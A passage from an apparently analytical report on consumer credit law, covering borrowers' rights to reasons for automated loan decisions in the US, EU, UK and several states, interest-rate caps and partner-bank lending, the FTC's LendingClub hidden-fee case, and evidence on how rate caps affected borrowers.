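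To compare offers, borrowers also need them to use the same measures. When one loan showed only an APR and the other showed total and monthly repayments, the share of correct answers fell by 40 percentage points for the easiest pair and 15 for the next. It rose by 31 points for the hardest pair, where relying on APR had misled most people. A borrower who compares a cash-advance app's fee with a credit card's APR faces a similar mismatch.

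The case for helping borrowers judge a price with comparable offers is stronger than the case for better explanations, because people can act on a total in pounds or dollars, and a list of risk factors contains no price. But comparison only helps borrowers who have offers to compare. People with low scores tend to get fewer offers, and those refused by every lender get none. If all the lenders add a large markup, even the cheapest offer includes one.

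Comparing offers does not help borrowers find errors in their data either. A woman whose credit file contains a stranger's unpaid debt may get a high quote from every lender that checks the file. Since the quotes would be similar, she might conclude that the price was fair. She could find the mistake only if a lender told her the reasons for its quote.

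## The legal right to reasons

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, but a borrower who accepts an expensive loan generally has no right to learn why it costs so much. European law gives more rights to both refused applicants and borrowers, though some are only weeks old. New rules in California and Colorado start on 1 January 2027.

### What a refused American can demand

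The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, require a US lender that refuses an application to send the applicant an adverse action notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, the lender must do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either list the lender's specific reasons or explain how to get them. If it only explains how to get them, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer, so an applicant who skims the letter can miss the deadline.

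A lender that refuses an applicant must give its principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score or internal policies. If it used a scoring model, the reasons must match the factors the model actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The official commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but says more than four are unlikely to help. It also accepts several ways of choosing them, including comparing the applicant with different groups, and the choice of group can change the main reason for a refusal.

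Many online customers ask for a rate before they formally apply. Under the CFPB's published definitions in Regulation B, whether they have a right to reasons depends on the lender's response. If the lender checks a person's details and tells her it won't lend, her request counts as an application and the lender must give her a notice. If it quotes her a rate she could qualify for, it may treat the request as an inquiry, and it doesn't have to explain a very high quote that she turns down. Upstart receives many rate requests that do not lead to a loan, and some of them probably end this way.

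Applicants whose income the software cannot confirm may also learn little about why they didn't get a loan. The lender can write to ask for the missing documents by a reasonable deadline, and if the applicant doesn't reply, the lender owes her nothing more. It can also reject an application as incomplete, but only if it doesn't have enough information to decide. A waitress who doesn't deposit her cash tips might be told only that her application was incomplete.

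Regulation B treats any right to put off a payment as credit, even without interest, so it can cover pay-later loans. First-time applicants refused by a pay-later lender may therefore have a right to reasons. Existing customers refused at the checkout may not, because the rules exclude most refusals to authorise a purchase on an account there.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second notice, often in the same letter, if the lender relied even partly on a credit report. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025), the first notice explains the lender's decision, and the second tells the applicant that the decision was based on negative information. The FCRA notice includes the credit score the lender used, up to four factors that lowered it (five if recent credit inquiries are among them) and the name of the credit agency. The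 lender cannot give these factors in place of its own reasons.

She can also get a free copy of her credit report if she asks within 60 days. This may help her more than the reasons do, because Belton and colleagues found that most people can spot false data when they see it.

### Why the borrower who accepts gets no reasons

Suppose a man applies for a $5,000 loan at 18% and the lender offers him 27%. Regulation B gives applicants a right to reasons after adverse action, which includes a refusal to lend on "substantially the terms requested" unless the lender makes a counteroffer that the applicant uses or expressly accepts. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes a counteroffer as a willingness to lend on terms other than those requested, which fits the 27% offer. If the man accepts it, the lender does not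 have to give him reasons. If he turns it down, the lender must send him a notice within 90 days of making the offer.

His claim may be even weaker if he never asked for a particular rate. Online forms often ask only how much the person wants to borrow and why. If he requests $5,000 over three years and the lender offers exactly that at 27%, it arguably hasn't refused him anything.

| What happens | Right to the lender's reasons under Regulation B |
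|---|---|
| He applies at 18% and the lender refuses | Yes, within 30 days |
| He applies at 18%, gets an offer of 27% and accepts | No |
| He applies at 18%, gets an offer of 27% and does not accept | Yes, within 90 days of the offer |
| He names no rate, gets an offer of 27% and accepts | No |
| He only asks what rate he could get, and the lender quotes 27% | Usually not |

Another exception applies when a comparison site sends one application to several lenders. If the applicant accepts one lender's offer, the others don't have to notify him. He could take the 27% loan without learning that a cheaper lender turned him down because of a mistake in his file.

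The counteroffer exception spares lenders from sending letters to many satisfied customers, since lenders and applicants often settle on a slightly different amount or term. But accepting an offer is poor evidence that a borrower is satisfied if he had no other. A lender may combine its counteroffer with an adverse action notice, which gives the applicant the reasons, or instructions for getting them, whether or not he accepts, but the law does not require this.

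A borrower given worse terms may get a risk-based pricing notice instead of reasons. The CFPB's *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices* requires a lender to send one if it used a credit report and, because of it, gave the customer materially worse terms than the best ones available to a substantial proportion of its customers. The lender doesn't have to compare every pair of customers. It can, for example, find the credit score that about 40% of its customers exceed and notify everyone below it.

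Under the CFPB's content rules, the notice includes the borrower's credit score, the main factors that lowered it and the agency that supplied it. It does not have to include the lender's best rate, how much more the borrower is paying or the lender's own estimate of the borrower's risk.

CFPB rules let a lender skip even this notice if it gives every applicant a credit score disclosure. For loans not secured by a home, the disclosure must show the score and how it compares with other people's, but it need not list the factors that lowered the score. Because every applicant gets the disclosure, borrowers can't tell from it whether they are paying more than other customers.

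The FCRA gives overcharged borrowers one other, narrow right. If a lender raised the price because of information from someone other than a credit agency, such as an employer, the borrower can ask in writing what kind of information it was, but he would not learn how much it added to his rate.

### The withdrawn circulars

In June 2022 the CFPB stated in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Not understanding its own model did not excuse a lender. In Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, the CFPB added that a lender could not tick the nearest box on the government's sample forms if its real reason was not listed. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent her money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague,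 and the lender would have to describe the spending that counted against her.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars had only interpreted existing law, so the withdrawal left the statute and Regulation B in force. Neither contains an exception for complicated models. The commentary still requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment, and gives "age of automobile" as an example.

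The main point of the 2022 circular therefore still holds. The 2023 circular's requirement for detail is easier to dispute, because under the commentary lenders also need not explain how or why a factor counted. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" accurately names a factor its model scored. An applicant could reply that the phrase covers too many facts to be a specific reason.

### Automated decisions under European law

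The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people the right to see their personal data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

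In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a credit agency cannot avoid the rules by leaving the final step to its client. The word "solely" had seemed to leave a gap where one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. The case concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions, but the lender would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

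On 27 February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*, the court found that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to show her how far different data would have changed the result.

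That is a counterfactual explanation, which borrowers may find harder to follow than a list of factors. Still, the ruling requires more than Regulation B, which lets an American lender name a factor without explaining its effect. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### The new rules on credit checks

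The EU has since written similar rights into its consumer credit law. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies when a credit check "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. The customer can ask for a clear explanation of the check, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review the check and the loan decision.

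If a lender refuses a borrower, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. Where relevant, it must also refer her to debt advice. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, or take information from social networks. These limits should keep some of the more doubtful alternative data out of the decision.

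Unlike the American right to reasons, the right to an explanation does not depend on a refusal. A borrower who accepts a loan at 27% can ask how the lender assessed him. But the explanation concerns his ability to repay, and the review covers the decision whether to lend. If the lender used a separate model to set its markup, Article 18 does not clearly require it to explain that model. The directive's pricing rules do require the lender to tell him if it used software to personalise his offer.

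Directive 2023/2225 required member states to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission was pursuing 23 member states for failing to report that they had fully adopted these laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU unveils latest infringement package*. Austria's new consumer credit law took effect on the due date and also covers pay-later offers, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the Handelsverband, the country's retail association. Spain was still behind in October, when the Commission gave it two more months, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

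The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a borrower generally cannot enforce it against a private lender until it becomes national law. In a country that has missed the deadline, borrowers still have their GDPR rights, which apply directly. Loans signed before 20 November 2026 mostly stay under the old credit rules.

Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the directive needs support from the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Providers and users of high-risk software will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

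The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it may add little for loan applicants. The Act lists pricing software as high-risk for life and health insurance but does not mention loan pricing, so a model that only estimates how much markup a borrower will accept might fall outside the high-risk rules.

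### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, lenders have been able to rely on most legal grounds to make significant decisions entirely by software, without having to show that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the borrower consented. Decisions that use sensitive data still face tighter limits.

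The lender must still give the customer information about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks and allow her to contest the result. These rights apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Court of Justice's rulings since Brexit, including the SCHUFA judgment, do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account. Under older consumer credit law, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit agency's information must tell her so and identify the agency, but it does not have to list its reasons.

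### California and Colorado

California's rules cover businesses above certain size thresholds whose software makes significant decisions without human involvement, including lending decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that these businesses must notify people before using the software, tell them on request how it processed their data, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules cover the "provision or denial" of a service, so they may not apply when a lender approves a loan but charges a high price for it.

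Most online borrowers will gain little from California's privacy law because it exempts both the personal information that lenders collect under the federal financial-privacy statute and much credit-report data.

Colorado's law offers borrowers more. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that dropped the earlier duties to manage risk and assess impact, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

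Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software materially influences a decision about a loan. After an adverse outcome, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The customer can ask for the system's name and developer and the types and sources of data it used. She can have wrong data corrected and get a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it.

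The right to correction does not extend to predictions or scores. A woman whose income is wrong in the lender's records can have it corrected, but she cannot demand a new risk estimate on the grounds that the model overestimates women's risk. The law also excludes fraud prevention and identity checks, so it may not help an honest applicant whom the software wrongly flags as a fraudster.

Unlike Regulation B, Colorado's law can treat a high price as an adverse outcome even if the borrower accepts it. The terms must be materially worse than those for similar customers and likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the loan. The second condition may defeat most claims. If a borrower pays three percentage points more than someone equally risky, the lender can point out that the borrower still got the loan. Borrowers also have no easy way to find out what similar customers paid. The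 law would be more useful to someone who gave up on a loan because the quote was so high.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and businesses and consumer groups disagree about the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. The state has promised only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules.

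### One refusal and one expensive loan

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because a stranger's unpaid debt is in her credit file. A man accepts a one-year loan from the same lender at 27.2%, although his break-even rate is 22.2%. The lender used software for both decisions, and no employee looked at either.

| Law | The refused woman | The man with the expensive loan |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, in force | Principal reasons, credit score and free credit report | Usually a pricing notice or score disclosure, with no reasons for the rate |
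| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Also the software's role, correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review | The same rights only if the price was likely to limit his access to the loan |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Little, because most lenders' data are exempt | Little, for the same reason |
| EU, GDPR in force; credit directive from 20 November 2026 where national law applies it | Explanation, human review and a way to contest the decision | Explanation of the credit check, but not clearly of the markup |
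| UK, current rules since February 2026 | Information about the decision, human review and a way to contest it | The same only if his rate counts as a significant decision, which is uncertain |

The woman can probably clear up the error under any of these systems except California's, and in California she could still use her federal rights. In the United States she would see "collection account" on the notice, order her credit report, dispute the debt and apply again. In the EU or the UK she could tell an employee that the debt is not hers and ask for a new decision. This could be quicker if the employee can check her claim, but the wrong entry would stay in the credit agency's file until she had it corrected.

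The man's best chance is in the EU, because his right to see his personal data should include the lender's estimate of his risk. SCHUFA gave the woman in the German case her score. With the estimate, he could work out roughly what the lender expects to earn on his loan before costs. To find the markup, he would also need to know those costs, and no law described here clearly requires the lender to disclose them.

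## Price law: disclosure, rate caps and unfair practices

No general US law requires a loan's price to match the borrower's risk and the lender's costs. Federal law makes lenders state the price, most states set a maximum, and regulators can act against lenders that mislead or exploit customers. A borrower can still overpay without the lender visibly breaking any of these rules. The man who accepted 27.2% when his break-even rate was 22.2% was given an accurate APR, his rate was below the common 36% maximum, and the lender told him nothing false.

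### What a lender has to disclose

The Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to tell borrowers, before they sign, the APR, the cost of the credit in dollars, the amount they will receive and the total they will repay. The Act does not limit any of these figures. They help borrowers compare offers but, as with Upstart's sample loan, do not show whether the price is fair for their risk.

No federal rule appears to require a lender to disclose that it personalised the price. A risk-based pricing notice covers only the effect of the credit report, so a lender that also raised the rate because it expected the borrower to accept the increase can omit that reason. A law New York passed in 2025 requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it exempts financial institutions covered by the federal financial-privacy statute, so it does little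 for borrowers.

The EU's new consumer credit directive requires lenders to tell consumers when they present a personalised offer based on automated processing of personal data. This probably applies both to lenders that set a rate from an applicant's income and payment history and to those that estimate how high a rate the applicant will tolerate. Nearly every online borrower may therefore see the same notice. The lender does not have to disclose what other customers pay or how much it adjusted the price. The notice may still prompt some people to look for another offer.

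### What a 36% cap allows

NCLC's *Interest Rate, Usury, & Other Credit Laws* notes that the United States generally has no national limit on interest rates, so the maximum depends on the state and often on the size of the loan. According to NCLC's *State Annual Percentage Rate (APR) Caps* (2025), 45 states and the District of Columbia cap the APR on a $500, six-month loan from a licensed non-bank lender, at rates from 16% to 305%, with a median of 39.5%. For a $10,000, five-year loan, 42 states and the District have a cap. Delaware and Missouri have no limit at all.

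A 36% rate cap can make a small loan unprofitable while still allowing a large markup on a bigger one. It lets a lender collect about $54 in interest and fees on $500 over six months, and about $3,245 on $5,000 over three years. A lender that spends $94 on checking and servicing each loan, as Upstart does, would lose money on the $500 loan even if the borrower was certain to repay. The cap would not have helped the safer nonprime borrowers whom Johnson and colleagues studied, because their inflated rates averaged only 26.5%.

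A rate cap that falls as loans get larger fits lenders' costs better than a single cap. NCLC reports that most states set lower caps for larger loans, and it calculates that a five-year, $10,000 loan costs the borrower over $4,000 more at 36% than at 25%.

Congress has set a 36% rate cap for military borrowers. CFPB's *You have rights under the Military Lending Act* explains that the cap protects service members on active duty, their spouses and some dependants. Lenders must count credit insurance, add-on products and application or participation fees towards the 36%, so they cannot avoid the cap by charging fees instead of interest. The Act covers credit cards, payday loans and most instalment loans, but not mortgages or car loans secured by the car. A lender that charges more than the cap may refuse to lend to military families.

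Lenders and regulators still disagree about which fees count toward the Military Lending Act's 36% rate cap. In 2022 the CFPB sued the cash-advance company MoneyLion, partly over loans tied to a paid membership. MoneyLion settled in November 2025 and agreed to pay customers $1.75 million, but the CFPB let it leave its annual membership fee out of the rate calculation. In *Lenders Should Approach the Recent CFPB–MoneyLion Military Lending Act Settlement With Caution*, the law firm Hinshaw warns that this approach raises questions about what the Act means.

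### Lending at another state's rate

In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a national bank may charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allows. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 (DIDMCA) gave federally insured state-chartered banks the same right. Non-bank lenders do not have this right and must normally follow the law of the borrower's state.

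A fintech company can avoid a state's rate cap by working with a partner bank. Suppose a woman in a state with a 36% cap borrows $2,000 through an app at 99%. The bank that formally lends her the money is in a state without a cap, so it can charge the rate its home state allows. A few days later it sells the loan to the company that runs the app, which would have broken her state's law by making the loan itself. Oregon's financial regulator has counted more than 31,000 loans above the state's 36% cap since 2020, worth at least $61 million, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Lawsuit Could Undo Oregon's Ban on High Interest Predatory Loans* (2026).

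Some partner-bank loans are cheaper. Most of the lenders in the study by Johnson and colleagues charged 36% or less. A company that can offer one set of prices nationwide also avoids the cost of adapting its loans to each state.

One legal risk for these companies was that the buyer of a loan might not be allowed to keep charging the bank's rate. The 2015 court ruling that Di Maggio and Yao studied created this risk in three states. In 2020 two federal bank regulators adopted rules that a rate that was legal when the bank made the loan stays legal after the loan is sold.

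States can also argue that the bank is a lender in name only, and a court may then have to decide which company is the "true lender". Some courts look only at whose name is on the contract. Others look for the company with the predominant economic interest, the one that puts up the money, bears the losses and keeps most of the profit. A bank that sells every loan after three days at a guaranteed price would probably fail this economic test, while a bank that keeps its loans would pass. At companies such as Upstart, whose partners keep some loans and pass on others, the answer could vary from loan to loan.

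In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted a rule that would have settled the question in the banks' favour, but Congress repealed it the following year. In a 2020 compromise, Colorado agreed not to challenge loans from two fintech companies and their partner banks if they met certain conditions, including an APR of no more than 36%.

### Colorado's opt-out

DIDMCA lets a state opt out of home-state rates for loans "made in such State". Colorado did so in 2023, and bank trade groups sued. They disagree with the state about whether an online loan is made only where the bank operates or also where the borrower lives. If the borrower's location counts, Colorado can apply its caps to every state-chartered bank that lends to its residents. Otherwise, the opt-out barely affects out-of-state lenders.

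A federal district judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the opt-out against the banks. On 10 November 2025, a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision by two votes to one. It held that a loan is made in the opt-out state if either the lender or the borrower is there, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Tenth Circuit grants rehearing en banc in Colorado opt out litigation* (2026).

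On 2 April 2026, the full Tenth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and set the panel's judgment aside, which in effect restored the order against Colorado (Orrick, *Tenth Circuit grants en banc review in Colorado DIDMCA opt-out case*, 2026). It asked both sides whether "loans made in such State" covers loans in which only the borrower is in the state. At the August hearing, judges were sceptical of Colorado's position, according to Berry's *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* (2026). No decision had appeared by early December.

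Oregon has fared better in court so far. Since June 2026 it has applied its 36% cap to out-of-state lenders' consumer finance loans of up to $50,000. On 3 December, a federal judge refused to block most of the law while the lenders' lawsuit continues, although she saw serious questions about federal banking law. She blocked one provision, which covered Oregonians who travel to another state and borrow there (Megaw, 2026, *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap*). Oregon is in a different appeals circuit, so a ruling against Colorado would not bind its courts.

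Congress could pass a law that supersedes both cases. Eighteen attorneys general have urged the House to reject H.R. 7866, which they believe would make it easier for online lenders to charge triple-digit rates through out-of-state banks, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Leads Coalition Urging Congress to Reject Giveaway to Predatory Lenders* (2026).

States can opt out only for state-chartered banks. Upstart plans to open a national bank, and Dave has applied for a national charter, so both could charge their home-state rates in Colorado and Oregon however the courts rule on the opt-outs.

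### When a hidden markup breaks the law

Federal law also bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive ones, and the CFPB can act against all three types.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. A lender that charges the 27.2% it quoted has not deceived the borrower merely by keeping its markup secret, since few sellers reveal their profit. It would have a weaker defense if its website promised a rate "based on your risk" while a separate model raised the rate for people without other offers.

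To show that a practice is unfair, a regulator must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh it. The man with the 27.2% loan pays $150 more than an equally risky customer who was quoted 24.2%. That is a modest loss for one person, but regulators can add up small losses across many customers. The lender would argue that the borrower saw the APR and could have gone elsewhere. The regulator could answer that he had no way to detect the overcharge, but that argument is weak if he would have taken the loan anyway.

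A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a customer's ability to understand the terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of the customer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them. This test fits the concealed markup best. Software that raises a borrower's rate because he has been refused twice and has a bill due tomorrow arguably exploits his inability to protect himself. But any lender with few competitors benefits from its customers' lack of choice, and the statute does not define when the advantage becomes unreasonable. The CFPB cannot declare rates above some level abusive, because Congress barred it from setting a usury limit.

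### LendingClub's hidden fee

The FTC's case against LendingClub shows how these rules work when a lender hides part of the price. *Federal Trade Commission v. LendingClub Corporation* (2018) reproduces an offer page for a $10,000 loan with 36 payments of $329.24, an interest rate of 11.39% and an APR of 14.98%. Below the figures were the words "No hidden fees" and a picture of a smiling masked bandit. But LendingClub deducted a fee, about 5% on average, before sending the money. The figures imply that this borrower would have received about $9,500.

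The offer page mentioned the fee only in a pop-up that appeared if the borrower clicked a small question mark beside "APR". The Truth in Lending statement came two pages later, after the borrower had accepted the offer and entered more personal details. The APR on the offer page was accurate and included the fee, but only someone who knew why an APR exceeds an interest rate could have inferred the fee from it.

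The fee left some borrowers with less money than they needed. One man applied for $15,000 to move house and received $14,000, which was not enough. Another borrowed $30,000 to pay off his credit cards but could not clear them because he received $1,200 less. LendingClub's own compliance staff had warned that the page was "likely to mislead the consumer", and one of its largest investors had raised the same concern. According to the FTC, the company still made the "No hidden fees" claim more prominent when it redesigned the application in 2014.

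The FTC also alleged that LendingClub told people "Hooray! Investors Have Backed Your Loan" when it knew that many of them would never get a loan, and that some then stopped looking elsewhere. A false approval can therefore lead applicants to overpay another lender if they no longer have time to compare offers.

LendingClub agreed to pay $18 million and to state clearly the amount of any up-front fee and the sum the borrower will receive, according to the FTC. The agency sent more than $9.7 million to 61,990 people (*Federal Trade Commission Returns More Than $9.7 Million To Consumers*), or about $157 each, much less than a typical fee.

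LendingClub reported that applications and complaints did not change noticeably after it dropped the "No hidden fees" claim in 2018. This may mean that the claim had misled few people. But LendingClub did not add a page showing the fee and the cash amount until February 2019, so its comparison does not show how borrowers react to a clearly stated fee.

The case against LendingClub was about hiding the fee, not the size of the fee. Upstart's sample loan has an 8.15% fee, higher than LendingClub's average, but Upstart lists it openly.

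### Whether a cash advance or a pay-later plan is credit

The Truth in Lending Act, the military cap and most state caps apply only to credit. A 36% annual rate on a $100 advance for ten days comes to 99 cents, so an app provider that charges $5 has a strong reason to argue that it is not lending. Such providers argue that workers who draw wages they have already earned owe no debt. Critics reply that the worker gets money now, repays it on payday and pays a fee, as with a loan.

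The CFPB has changed its position several times, as set out in its *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products* (2025).

| Date | What the CFPB did |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Decided that free, employer-linked advances on wages already earned were not credit |
| June 2024 | Proposed to treat all such advances as credit, and express fees and some tips as part of its price |
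| January 2025 | Rescinded the 2020 opinion but did not adopt the proposal |
| May 2025 | Withdrew both the 2020 opinion and the rescission |
| December 2025 | Decided that advances meeting four conditions are not credit, even if the worker pays a fee, and formally withdrew the 2024 proposal |

Under the December 2025 opinion, the advance must not exceed the wages that payroll records show the worker has earned. The company must recover the money through payroll, not from the worker's bank account. If the paycheck is too small to repay the advance, the company must have no claim against the worker, and must not send the debt to collectors or report it to credit agencies. It also must not assess the worker's credit risk.

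Dave does not meet these conditions, because it estimates customers' pay from their bank transactions and collects from their accounts. But the CFPB left open whether other advances are credit. It also decided that express fees and tips are usually not part of the price of credit even when the advance is credit, so an app might not have to include them in an APR. That reasoning does not clearly apply to Dave's current fee, which is mandatory. Apps that deal directly with workers advanced about $9.1 billion to 3 million people in 2022, so this open question affects many borrowers.

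The opinion interprets only the federal disclosure rules, so courts can still find that an advance is a loan under state law. Nevada and Missouri passed laws in 2023 that regulate providers separately from lenders, and several other states have followed. By contrast, California's rules, in force since February 2025, classify many of these advances as loans and count tips and express fees as charges. The same $5 fee can be an interest charge in one state and a service fee in another.

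The Truth in Lending Act generally covers credit that carries a finance charge or runs to more than four instalments. An interest-free pay-later plan with four payments meets neither condition, so the lender doesn't have to state an APR. A plan with compulsory instalment fees, like the one Dave is testing, would probably be covered. In May 2024 the CFPB decided that many pay-later accounts should follow some credit card rules, such as those on disputes and refunds, but it withdrew that decision a year later. In 2025 New York passed a law that requires pay-later lenders to get a licence. The law was to take effect 180 days after the state's regulator issued detailed rules.

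### Price rules in Europe and India

The EU directive requires member states to prevent excessively high interest rates, APRs or total costs, for example by capping them, but lets each country set the level. A limit on total cost can suit small loans better than an APR cap, because it does not penalise a loan for being short.

British lenders have had a broader duty since July 2023. The "price and value" part of the FCA's Consumer Duty requires a lender to make sure that its price is reasonable compared with the benefits to the customer, and to consider whether some groups of customers get worse value. This addresses overcharging more directly than any US rule does. A lender that charged nonprime borrowers eight percentage points more than equally risky prime ones would have to justify the difference to the FCA, even if it had disclosed every rate correctly.

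But the duty does not set a maximum price, and lenders may charge riskier customers more. Fair value is partly a matter of judgement, and the lender makes that judgement first. Customers cannot sue over a breach, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free.

India relies more on disclosure and a right to cancel. Under the Reserve Bank of India's 2025 digital lending directions, a lender must give the borrower a standard summary that includes the APR, and it cannot charge fees that the summary leaves out. Borrowers have at least one day to return the money without a penalty, paying only the interest for that time and possibly a processing fee. An app that works with several lenders must show all the matching offers, including their APRs, without steering the customer to one. This comparison rule could reduce markups for people who get several offers,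 but the directions do little for people who get only one because they do not cap prices.

### Who saves and who loses access

The UK's cap on payday loans has had the most favourable results. Before the cap, lenders charged up to 4% a day and a typical customer took six loans a year, according to the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*. The cap, in force since January 2015, limits charges to 0.8% of the loan per day and total interest and fees to the amount borrowed.

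The FCA (2017) reports that the cost of a typical loan fell from over £100 to about £60, and estimates that 760,000 borrowers save £150 million a year, or about £197 each. The default rate in 2016 was about a third of the 2014 rate. The cap was not the only cause, because the FCA also introduced affordability checks and limits on renewing loans. The default rate also fell partly because lenders turned away more people who were likely to default. Before the cap, the FCA expected about 7% of borrowers to lose access.

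The British cap allows £24 in charges on a £100 loan for 30 days, while a typical US cap of 36% a year would allow about £3. UK lenders could therefore still cover the cost of small loans, which may explain why more borrowers there saved money without losing access to credit.

Illinois introduced a 36% cap in March 2021 that counts fees as well as interest. Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller (2023), in *Credit for me but not for thee*, compared credit records there with those in neighbouring Missouri, which has no cap, before and after the change. The cap cut the number of instalment loans to subprime borrowers by 38% but raised their average size by 35%, which implies that the total amount lent to these borrowers fell by only about 16%. Among people with VantageScores below 500, the number of loans fell by 57% and the amount lent fell by 26%. The smallest loans disappeared first, as one would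 expect, since fixed costs make up so much of their price. Loans to prime borrowers rose by 16%.

Banks and credit unions were exempt from the cap but made few extra loans to subprime borrowers in the six months after it, according to American Banker's *Interest rate caps make loans less available to subprime borrowers*. Many people who lost access told the researchers that their finances had got worse. The respondents were customers of online lenders, not a random sample. The credit records cover only those six months, and neither result shows how borrowers had adapted a few years later.

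Consumer advocates reach the opposite conclusion. The Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!* estimates that the cap saves Illinois consumers $663.9 million a year in interest and fees. It also reports that lending rose from just over $1 billion in 2019 to $1.4 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. The institute's earlier report, *The Predatory Loan Prevention Act is Working*, found that lower-income, Black and Latino borrowers had paid a disproportionate share of the old charges and so received a disproportionate share of the savings. In a poll, more than three-quarters of respondents said they had met their need for cash without cutting back on essentials.

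The savings figure overstates the gain because it includes charges on loans that people no longer get. A woman who used to pay $300 in charges on a loan to repair her car has saved $300, but her car may still be broken. The growth in lending does not show that she can still borrow, since it could consist of larger loans to safer people. But if she used to renew the loan every month, losing it may have been good for her. The studies do not show how many former borrowers were in each position.

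Some Illinois borrowers still pay more than 36%. The law forbids partner-bank arrangements meant to evade the cap, but Woodstock reports that lenders continue to make loans at triple-digit rates through banks in states without caps.

The evidence from Chile is less favourable to caps. Cuesta and Sepúlveda, in *Price Regulation in Credit Markets*, studied a cut of 20 percentage points in the maximum rate. Interest rates fell by 9%, but the number of loans fell by 19%. They estimate that borrowers as a whole lost the equivalent of 2.5% of average income, and that riskier borrowers lost more. Madeira (2019) compared households just above and just below the new limit and found that those above it were 8.7% less likely to get credit.

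The estimated loss depends on treating a borrower's willingness to pay for a loan as a measure of its value to her. Bar-Gill and colleagues would object that borrowers who are too optimistic about repaying will overvalue loans. If many Chilean borrowers were too optimistic, the cap did less harm than estimated and may have protected some of them.

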